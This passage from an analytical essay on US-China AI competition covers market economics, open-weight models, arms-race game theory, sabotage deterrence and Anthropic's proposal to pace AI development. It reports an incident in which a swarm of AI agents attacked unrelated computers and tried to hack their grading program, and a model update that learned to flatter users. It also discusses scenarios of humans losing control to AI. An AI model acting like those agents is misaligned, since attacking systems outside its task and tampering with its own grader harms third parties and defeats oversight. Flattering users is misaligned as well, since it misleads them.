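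None of these guarantees a monopoly. MySpace had a large network before Facebook and lost it within a few years, and TikTok later grew alongside Facebook.

### Can one company supply AI most cheaply?

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one company can supply it more cheaply than several could. Let C(Q) be the cost of producing a quantity Q, which two companies might split into Q1 and Q2. The condition is:

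C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think AI may be a natural monopoly, because training a leading model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib disagree. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), they argue that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train. They put the cost of answering ChatGPT's users at perhaps $5 billion, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion.

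Those figures technically satisfy the condition, since one company would spend $6 billion, while two companies that each trained a model and split the same users would spend $7 billion. But the second company adds only 17% to the total, whereas a second railway would add 83% if laying track cost $5 billion and running trains cost $1 billion. OpenAI's revenue alone could have paid for eight companies to train models and for answering all the users, if competition had left prices unchanged. This calculation leaves out research and expansion, on which the leading companies spend so much that they lose money.

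A company that can live without the very best model pays much less. Epoch AI's researchers have estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves about every eight months. They have also estimated that the computing bill for the largest training runs doubles about every eight months. If both trends hold, a company that is τ months behind pays this share of what the leader is spending now:

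follower's cost / leader's cost = 2^(−τ/4)

Staying six months behind would cost about 35% as much as leading, and staying a year behind about 13%. Goldstein and Salib add that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. In a 2020 study, OpenAI researchers found that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power had a prediction error only about 12% higher. That small difference can still determine whether a model finishes a long job or loses track of it halfway through.

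The same arithmetic also supports the opposite view, because the follower's costs keep rising too. Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on a training run today. In three years, on the same trends, the leader would spend about $23 billion and a company six months behind would spend about $8 billion. Few start-ups could raise $8 billion for a model that is already second-best. Revenue may not grow fast enough to cover such runs either. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of $25 billion in March 2026, roughly double its 2025 revenue, whereas costs on Epoch AI's trend nearly triple each year. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* urges governments to act quickly to prevent a winner-take-all market in AI models.

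Self-improving AI could further reduce the number of competitors. Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on followers being able to catch up cheaply, which is least certain in an intelligence explosion.

The lead in AI has changed hands often so far. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the world's best model in the past few years. Two start-ups overtook Google, which had looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017. Its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had the money and data centres to exploit it. A market with three or four leaders seems more likely than a monopoly, though rising costs could make it hard for new companies to join them.

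### Do users, data and habit protect the leader?

AI has few of the network effects that Facebook has. Someone who asks Claude to check a contract gains nothing if their neighbours use it too.

Learning from users is a more plausible route to a single winner. Goldstein and Salib think it matters much less than it did, because developers now improve their models mainly with hard problems that a computer can mark, as DeepSeek did with R1. The scarce resource is engineers who can design good problems, and a company doesn't need customers to do this. Relying too much on users' feedback can even make a model worse. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models after training on users' approval had taught the model to flatter them.

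Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, takes the opposite view of customers' data. In an essay described in the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, he argues that businesses using a closed model give up knowledge as well as money, because they reveal what they know when they correct the model's work. If he is right, the companies with the most business customers will learn things they could not learn from invented problems. Goldstein and Salib concede that this kind of learning could become important again as AI moves into jobs that nobody can simulate well, such as an electrician's.

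Business customers switch easily between AI models. Programmers who use Cursor can pick from a list of models, and Graylin reports that the most popular one changed nearly every month in 2025. Lindy, an American company that sells AI automation, moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek, according to AI Central's *The Undercut*. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, many developers turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2. It cost a sixth as much as Anthropic's models and soon passed them on OpenRouter, an American service that routes requests to whichever model the customer chooses (Hindustan Times' *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*).

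Ordinary users seem more loyal. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in February 2026, although OpenAI had repeatedly lost the lead in model quality. A chatbot that remembers years of someone's conversations may become harder to leave. That would help a company keep its customers, but a rival country's chatbot could keep its users the same way.

### Are models becoming a commodity?

Shyam Sankar said AI models were becoming commodities, and many prices support that claim. OpenAI initially charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model in 2025. That August, it charged $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model. Goldstein and Salib treat this drop as a sign of fierce competition.

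The price of the best models has since gone up again. GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million tokens of input in July 2026, four times as much as GPT-5. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14, about one thirty-fifth as much as GPT-5.5. The price of a given level of ability keeps falling, but companies can still charge high prices for abilities that only the newest models have.

Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that, by Mozilla's figures, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the money. Closed models therefore earn roughly 12 times as much for the same amount of work. Customers would not pay that much more if the two were interchangeable. Some need the closed models' extra ability, and others may be paying for support, security or a familiar name.

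Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, expects the premium to disappear. In *China has all but caught up*, he predicts that companies with no lasting technical advantage will face more competitors, then price wars, then scarce profits. A price war would be bad for American investors, but it would be unlikely to make China the single winner, since Chinese developers charge even less than American ones.

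### A dominant company is not a dominant country

Even if one company captured the AI market, its home country would not automatically dominate other countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but the Netherlands is not a superpower. The Dutch government can tax ASML and limit its exports, which gives it real influence over one product, but most of the benefit from advanced chips goes to the people and companies who use them.

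A country can also dominate the AI market without a dominant company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could compete fiercely for decades while all the top suppliers remained American. So Goldstein and Salib's argument against a monopoly doesn't establish whether two countries will share the market.

The two governments have made a single world market unlikely in any case. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to customers in China, and Beijing decides which chatbots the Chinese public may use. ByteDance's Chinese chatbot, Doubao, has more than 100 million daily users. A Chinese company that came second in the world would still have one of the world's largest home markets, without competition there from OpenAI or Anthropic.

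Goldstein and Salib also describe a future in which the suppliers of AI keep little of the wealth it creates. In 2045, four companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profits to about 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each, a margin like that of American grocery stores. Even if all four were American, their combined profits would be about 0.06% of a world economy worth $672 trillion. The much larger gains would go to whoever used AI well, in whichever country. The scenario assumes thin margins, and a company with a lasting technical lead would earn more, but it shows how a technology can transform the world without making the country that sells it dominant.

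### American companies on Chinese models

Chinese developers have taken the lead in open-weight models. In August 2026, American customers sent 60% of their OpenRouter tokens to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Among OpenRouter's customers worldwide, Chinese models handled close to 60% of tokens by the summer of 2026, nearly three times their January share (Rogin and Frankel, *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*).

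OpenRouter is not typical of the market. Its customers are developers who like to shop around, and its figures leave out everyone who pays OpenAI or Anthropic directly. The figures also measure usage in tokens, so a cheap model doing a long, routine job counts for more than an expensive model that gives a short answer to a hard question. On the other hand, they leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, so nobody knows the true share.

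In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into this trend. They questioned DoorDash, Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built its own coding model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. All three said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

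The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models with telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress heard warnings about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen think AI models could be worse, because people can copy, adapt and rename them until nobody knows where a product's model came from. They say replacing one can take months of work. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

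Chinese models have also spread abroad less visibly, as the basis for other countries' models. Rakuten released Japan's largest model in March 2026 with some government money, and its configuration files showed that the company had built it from DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built from Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Graylin counts more than 700 million downloads of Qwen models and 180,000 models derived from them. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one company's computers may fetch the same file many times.

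### What lock-in does a free model create?

A downloaded model gives its maker less power over users than a closed one. Alibaba cannot delete Qwen from a server in Singapore or raise the price of a copy that is already there. In the clearest recent case of a government cutting customers off from a model, an order from Washington kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition also pushes prices towards the cost of computing, because any company with servers can offer an open-weight model.

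Users still depend on Chinese developers for the next version. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the House chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing did so, a company such as Anysphere could keep its existing model but would slowly fall behind. It would then have to adapt a different model, reusing its own data and tests, which would be expensive and annoying but much easier than replacing radios on thousands of towers.

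Customers could become more locked in to the products and services sold around a model than to the model itself. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's approach with Huawei's telecoms business, in which the profit and the dependence come from what is sold around a cheap product. A ministry that runs a free Chinese model on a Chinese cloud, with Chinese chips and engineers, would find it hard to switch suppliers, whereas an American company that runs the same model on Amazon's servers would not.

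The chairmen first recommend building American open-weight models that can compete on price and performance. That makes sense only if customers would still switch to them, so the chairmen seem to believe the lock-in is weak for now. Uren thinks a good American alternative is the best remedy and finds the chairmen vague about the security risks. Hidden flaws are a fair concern, but they are a reason to test a model thoroughly before connecting it to a power station, whatever its market share.

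### Does the largest ecosystem set the rules?

According to the AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here means the chips, models, software and developers that work together. The claim is that size brings control of standards, which in turn brings the benefits.

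Large companies have a clear advantage in setting technical standards. OpenAI's early lead made its format for exchanging messages with a model common, and DeepSeek designed its own service to accept software written for that format. But this helped DeepSeek, because OpenAI's customers could switch to it by changing a few lines of code. A leader can use a standard to keep rivals out only if it owns the standard and refuses to share it.

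Nvidia is the strongest example of ecosystem lock-in in AI, and this favours the United States. Most AI developers write their programs with tools that Nvidia made for its own chips, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Nvidia uses this lock-in to argue for looser export controls, which would keep China dependent on American technology. Graylin points out that Chinese developers are already adapting their models to domestic chips, and hope eventually to export a complete set of Chinese technology.

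Laws and safety rules depend less on the size of a country's AI industry. The European Union has no AI companies as large as America's or China's, but its AI Act applies to anyone who sells there, and companies want its 450 million customers. China is relying more on diplomacy. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how companies release and reuse open models. Membership does not oblige anyone to buy Chinese AI, but it may make Chinese rules more familiar and convenient.

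Rogin and Frankel describe a subtler worry, that Chinese models could carry Beijing's political assumptions into software used by hospitals, banks and governments for decades. Chinese developers must follow the Party's rules on content. Users who download a model can retrain it, but many won't bother, and some won't realize they should. The models therefore give Beijing some influence over the software built on them, but well short of control.

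Those who set a standard do not always keep the rewards. European governments and companies created GSM, the standard that most of the world adopted for digital mobile phones in the 1990s. Nokia and Ericsson did very well from it for more than a decade. Then Apple and Google took over the most profitable part of the business with smartphones that ran on the networks Europeans had designed.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

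Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether inventing the best technology makes a country powerful. In the doctoral thesis behind his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding (2021) describes the standard explanation that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new industries and collecting monopoly profits from them. He thinks the larger gains come from general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and are useful almost everywhere. He told the China Leadership Monitor, in *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, that a technology has an impact only when it spreads to its potential users, who in electricity's case were in nearly every part of the economy.

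He tests the two explanations on three industrial revolutions.

| Period | Celebrated new industry and its leader | General-purpose technology and who spread it best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1780–1840 | Cotton textiles, Britain | Iron machinery, Britain | Britain became the most productive economy |
| About 1870–1914 | Chemicals, Germany | Machine tools and interchangeable parts, United States | The United States overtook Britain |
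| About 1960–2000 | Consumer electronics and memory chips, Japan | Computers, United States | Japan failed to overtake the United States |

The second case shows the mechanism best. German chemists led the world, but dyes and drugs were a small part of the economy. Machine tools had wider uses because they cut metal precisely enough for workers to assemble products from interchangeable parts. The British had invented many of these tools, and French gunsmiths had experimented with such parts in the 18th century, but Americans carried the method from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Ding attributes this spread to a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, and to schools and professional societies that taught them common methods. Although Germany had better top scientists, the United States had more people who could apply a known technique in an ordinary factory.

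The third case resembles today's debate. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that the American policy establishment feared in the 1980s that Japan's strength in electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economy. Japanese companies did take much of the chip market. But American businesses were quicker to put computers to use, partly because American universities trained far more software engineers, and Japan never caught up.

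Ding's theory has limits, some of which he accepts. On a podcast by the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), he said that the book is about how technology helped Britain lead in productivity, if technology was what mattered, and is not an overall explanation of why Britain became a great power. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, titled his contribution to a roundtable on the book "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions" (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*). Politics is hard to leave out today, when one country can deny another the chips it needs to use AI widely.

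Three cases are also a very small sample. In the first, Britain led in both the celebrated industry and the general technology, so its success fits either explanation. Japan's failure to overtake the United States had other possible causes, including a banking crisis and an ageing population. Electricity could not improve itself, but if AI learns to do so, its inventor might gain so much so quickly that these precedents would be a poor guide.

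The theory does not simply favour China, although China's national AI policy is mostly about adoption. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. Setting a target for the use of AI agents is much easier than training several million people to use them well.

### Who is adopting AI faster?

No available figure shows clearly which country is ahead in adoption. In the last quarter of 2025, 38% of American employees told Gallup that their workplace had integrated AI, essentially the same as three months earlier. In a large survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, 80% of firms reported no effect from AI on productivity or employment, according to the Deccan Herald's *AI adoption*. Models have improved much since then, so both surveys may understate AI's current use and effects.

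China's official internet research centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. That includes people who tried a chatbot once or twice, whereas Gallup asked about workplaces, so we can't use the two figures to judge which country is ahead. Evidence from industry is firmer. China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots, according to Graylin. Z.ai earns over 60% of its revenue by setting up AI on business customers' own premises. The United States has larger AI companies and many more data centres to run models for customers. China may be ahead in factories and the United States in offices, but no one has measured both countries in the same way.

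Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, call AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they expect adoption to be slow everywhere, because they think the speed at which people and organisations change will set the pace of AI's effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but patients will not benefit sooner if clinical trials still take years. They then ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient, which a country could do whether or not it had the best model.

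They do take self-improving AI seriously, and plan to test for it with long, messy tasks that have no simple right answer. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. The article launches a new research organisation, so its view that adoption will be slow is more a starting assumption than a finding. Many heads of AI companies assume instead that superintelligence would remove the obstacles to adoption.

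How much a six-month lead is worth to an economy depends on which of them is right. A hospital that needs three years to change its records, routines and training will gain little from getting the best model half a year before a hospital in Shanghai. The head start would be worth much more if AI agents could reorganise the hospital themselves, but the agents would still need its doctors, lawyers and regulators to agree.

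## Does acting on the race claim make both countries less safe?

Two countries can make each other less safe even when both only want protection. One arms out of fear, the other can't be sure what the arms are for and arms too, and each then faces a more dangerous rival. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. If one exists in AI, the United States could stay ahead of China and still be in more danger than before.

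In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell whether a country is preparing to attack or to defend. AI clearly meets the second condition. Anthropic shared its Mythos model so that others could repair their software, but China has voiced concern that the model could be used as a weapon against it, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Both views are reasonable, because a software flaw that Mythos finds for repair can also be used in an attack.

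Boasting about military AI makes this worse. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's importance in the war with Iran, and almost certainly frightened America's adversaries anyway.

Jervis also recognized that restraint reassures a rival that is afraid but encourages one that wants to expand. There is evidence for both readings of China, which fears losing access to chips and also claims Taiwan.

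### Racing against rivals who had stopped or barely started

In 2022 the researchers Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl used two episodes from nuclear history to warn policymakers about claims of new arms races.

The United States began work on an atomic bomb out of fear that Germany would build one. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in 1938, and the following summer Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to a bomb. The full American project began in 1942. That year, German officials concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and kept only a modest research effort. The Americans had no firm evidence of this until late 1944, when an intelligence team read captured papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project after learning that the Germans had given up. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the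 first test took place two months after Germany surrendered.

Meanwhile, the project had also helped to start a race with the Soviet Union. American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission to keep Germany from learning about their work. In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, guessed that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin.

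After Sputnik, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the danger of this "missile gap". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting about his rockets. In 1961 satellite photographs helped to show that he had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, probably four, while the United States had many more. Kennedy's government went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054.

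In both cases the Americans discovered their mistake but continued the programmes, which by then had budgets, factories and new justifications. An AI race supported as insurance, to be cancelled if China turns out not to be racing, would probably be similarly hard to stop.

But two mistaken races don't prove that restraint is safe. In 1939 the fear of Germany was sensible, and ignoring it could have been catastrophic if Germany had continued its work. Restraint did fail with biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in that programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

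China's position in AI also differs from Germany's in 1944, because Chinese developers are only months behind American ones. But the American belief that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first is doubtful.

### A game with two countries

A simple game shows when fear alone is enough to cause a race. Each country either holds back or races to superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets 3. If either races, there is a probability p that humans lose control of the AI, in which case both get 0. If humans keep control, a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 1, while if both race, each gets 2. The table gives the average payoff to a country for each choice.

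| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 1 − p |
| **Race** | 4(1 − p) | 2(1 − p) |

Suppose p is 10%. A country that races then gets 3.6 rather than 3 if its rival holds back, and 1.8 rather than 0.9 if its rival races. Each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.8, although both would get 3 if they both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not help, because a government that was sure its rival would hold back would still race.

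Suppose p is 40%. Racing alone is then worth only 2.4, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a government that expects the other to hold back should do the same. A government that expects the other to race should still race, since 1.2 is better than 0.6. This makes the game a stag hunt, which Alvin Graylin used to describe the two countries' different goals. The switch happens at p = 1/4, where the value of racing alone, 4(1 − p), equals 3.

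How much trust does restraint then need? If q is the probability that the other country will hold back, holding back is the better choice when:

q > (1 − p) / 3p

The more dangerous both governments think racing is, the less they have to trust each other. At a 30% risk, a government needs to be at least 78% sure that its rival won't race. At a 40% risk it needs to be more than 50% sure, and at 70% only about 14%.

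Nobody knows whether the real risk of losing control to AI is above or below 1/4. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This suggests that putting the risk above 1/4 is not a fringe view, although the emergence of such AI is not the same as losing control to it.

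The threshold also depends on the value of winning. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, governments would be tempted to race until the risk passed 70%. Telling leaders that the winner takes everything therefore encourages them to accept more danger, whether or not the claim is true.

The game assumes, among other simplifications, that both governments agree on p. If they disagree, persuading only one government of the danger is not enough to prevent a race. For example, if Washington thinks the risk is 10% and Beijing thinks it is 50%, Washington will race, and Beijing, knowing this, will race too.

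It also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one, though each would probably take more safety shortcuts with a rival close behind. If the risk were 20% with one racer and 70% with two, a country facing a determined racer would get 0.8 by giving way and only 0.6 by racing. The game would then resemble chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, so each government would have a reason to look reckless.

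Real governments also choose more than once. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each can punish the other later for racing, which may be enough to sustain restraint. This works badly if the first race produces a permanent winner. Companies do most of the racing, often against domestic rivals, so two governments that agreed to hold back would still have to stop the companies.

In this game, safety research can help or hurt both countries, depending on whether they were already racing. If it cuts the risk from 40% to 10%, two countries that were racing anyway see their payoffs rise from 1.2 to 1.8 each. But two countries that were holding back out of fear may be tempted to race, and if both did, their payoffs would fall from 3 to 1.8 each. This is a reason to pursue agreements alongside the research, which is still valuable if restraint fails.

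### How much safety can a leader afford?

"Racing to the Precipice", which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first published in 2013, models a race between several teams to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, and a higher level slows it down. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI is safe.

The result depends on enmity, written e. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind a rival's safe victory. At e = 1 it regards that as no better than disaster. When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader can afford:

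safety = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader bought more, the follower would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's AI is safe with a probability of 60%.

The winner can therefore be made safer by increasing the leader's advantage or by reducing hostility between the rivals. American policy has mostly tried to widen the lead, but doing so may also increase hostility. If the lead rises to 0.4 and enmity to 0.8, the probability of a safe outcome falls to 50%. Whether chip controls help or harm safety depends on whether they change the lead or the hostility more, and nobody has measured that.

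Armstrong and his co-authors also found that more teams make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, better knowledge of everyone's abilities does too, because a team that knows exactly how far behind it is knows how much safety to sacrifice. Public rankings of models provide this knowledge. Openness about safety precautions, by contrast, could help rivals trust each other.

People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. "The Manhattan Trap", by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that if they are right, China has every reason to stop an American project, by force if necessary. A hurried project might also lose control of its AI, and a successful one would put enormous power in the hands of a few Americans. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust, like the stag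 hunt, and that cooperation is possible. Their argument is strongest against people who believe both that superintelligence is decisive and that it is hard to control. Someone who thinks control will be easy would still see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a less hopeful result. In its model, the size of a catastrophe that would hit everyone does nothing to deter racing. To see why in the two-country game, suppose that losing control reduces each country's payoff by an extra amount D. Against a rival that is already racing, a country gets 2(1 − p) − pD if it races and (1 − p) − pD if it doesn't. Both payoffs include the same pD term, so the size of D doesn't affect which choice is better. Governments that are sure a race will happen can therefore join it even if they know it may kill everyone.

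In the same model, the countries can escape the race if the winner shares the prize. Suppose a country that races alone must hand over 1 of its 4 points. It then gets 3(1 − p), which is less than 3 at any risk above zero. The country that held back gets 2(1 − p), the same as if it had raced. This removes both the temptation to race alone and the fear of being the only one to hold back. But it would be hard to make a superpower with superintelligence keep its promise to share.

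### Fighting before anyone has won

Loss of control is the only disaster in the game. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, adds two older dangers. The United States might provoke a race and lose it, or the race might lead to war.

War becomes more likely when both sides expect to win, and AI makes it easier for them to misjudge their chances. Analysts can't count an AI model's capabilities the way they count missiles and aircraft. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already disabled its systems. If AI speeds up fighting, leaders may feel they have no time to think and let machines make more decisions. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", to retaliate if its leaders were killed. Leaders who felt their country was falling behind might want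 a similar system.

Rendall and colleagues doubt, for now, that China would attack to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence first. Most leaders still treat superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres to stop work that looks harmless would be extremely risky. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and China might take a similar risk if American AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, says that a lead that looks comfortable to Americans could look to Beijing like "a closing window".

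Ferguson thinks this danger is much nearer than most experts do. He compares the months in which only the United States had Mythos-level models to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He thinks China might respond by targeting Taiwan's chip factories. It could do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. Washington would then have to decide whether to fight over customs duties.

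No such crisis had occurred by the end of November 2026, when Xi hugged Trump at Shenzhen airport. A half-year American lead in hacking was evidently not enough by itself to start a war, though that doesn't refute Ferguson. A lead in self-improving AI could look much more threatening, and most of the factories that make the best chips would still be in Taiwan, which China claims.

### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

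In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the fear of attack can be a source of stability, because any great power would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The sabotage could escalate in stages. Spies would watch the rival's project, and insiders or hackers might then quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, the attacker could openly disable data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

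Wang had bought the "AI war" advertisement six weeks before "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared, and Schmidt's commission had written that America "must win". Those positions are compatible with the paper, which still calls for the United States to compete in chips, drones and the use of AI, and opposes only a rush to monopolize superintelligence. But the paper also implies that the contest Wang advertised can't safely be won outright. It warns that officials afraid of falling behind might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control.

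Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage would probably fail as a deterrent. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly hidden, so nobody knows when to strike. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of losing control of AI, identified changes the plan would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

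It is also unclear how much damage sabotage would do. A company with copies of its model elsewhere might lose only weeks. The plan works only while each side's data centres stay vulnerable, but most people who worry about China want American laboratories to be much better protected. Securing them would remove China's means of deterrence, and Beijing might feel pressed to act before the work was finished.

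The threat could still discourage an open bid for dominance because no government could rule out an attack. A misjudged strike could also start the war it was meant to prevent.

### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

The usual reply to this is that if one side holds back, the other will pull ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the most prominent attempt to propose restraint while taking that worry into account.

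Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

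He proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each leading company, with access much like an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a complete pause.

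Bauschard explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development on their own only by as much as they lead China. If they slowed down more than that, Chinese projects would take the lead, run the risks that American companies had avoided, and perhaps gain the power to dominate democracies militarily.

Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to make AI safer, but the American lead is four to eight months by most measures. To get the time he wants, either China must slow down as well or the lead must grow. Amodei asks for both. He wants Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) and to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. In May his company, Anthropic, had urged the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic argues that China is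 most likely to cooperate on safety if America secures its advantage first.

The Chinese response was discouraging. Laurie Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that the state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that *China Daily* said a global framework without China "is not quite global", but also argued that the two countries should cooperate on dangers that neither can manage alone. Beijing has its own reasons to attack Amodei, who wants to deny it chips. Still, he would eventually have to persuade these readers, and they saw his request for restraint and his request for a bigger lead as one plan.

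*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) builds on the work of Armstrong and his co-authors and uses a formal model to find four possible situations. Which one arises depends on the gap between the countries, the winner's advantage, the harm a catastrophe would do and uncertainty about the technology. Both countries may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth situation, the leader would pause but the follower sprints to take advantage. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei has the fourth situation in mind, but in the model the follower stops sprinting when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing.

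That criticism is fair, though having fewer chips could still slow a country that is behind, even if it never became afraid. The criticism also suggests that the November warning in the Party journal *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion may matter more for American safety than extending the lead by another month.

Checking compliance is harder still. Amodei takes the US-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as a model for a speed limit on self-improving AI. SALT limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. But from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where an AI is answering users' questions. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty covered tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because nobody could reliably detect underground tests from a distance. An early AI agreement that covered only what can be reliably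 detected from a distance would cover very little. Evaluators inside the companies could see much more, but China would have to admit them too.

Others think the plan gives the industry too much control over itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. The Toda Peace Institute had objected to Amodei's earlier idea of a coalition of democracies, arguing that a closed group would struggle to verify what outsiders were doing and to win their acceptance.

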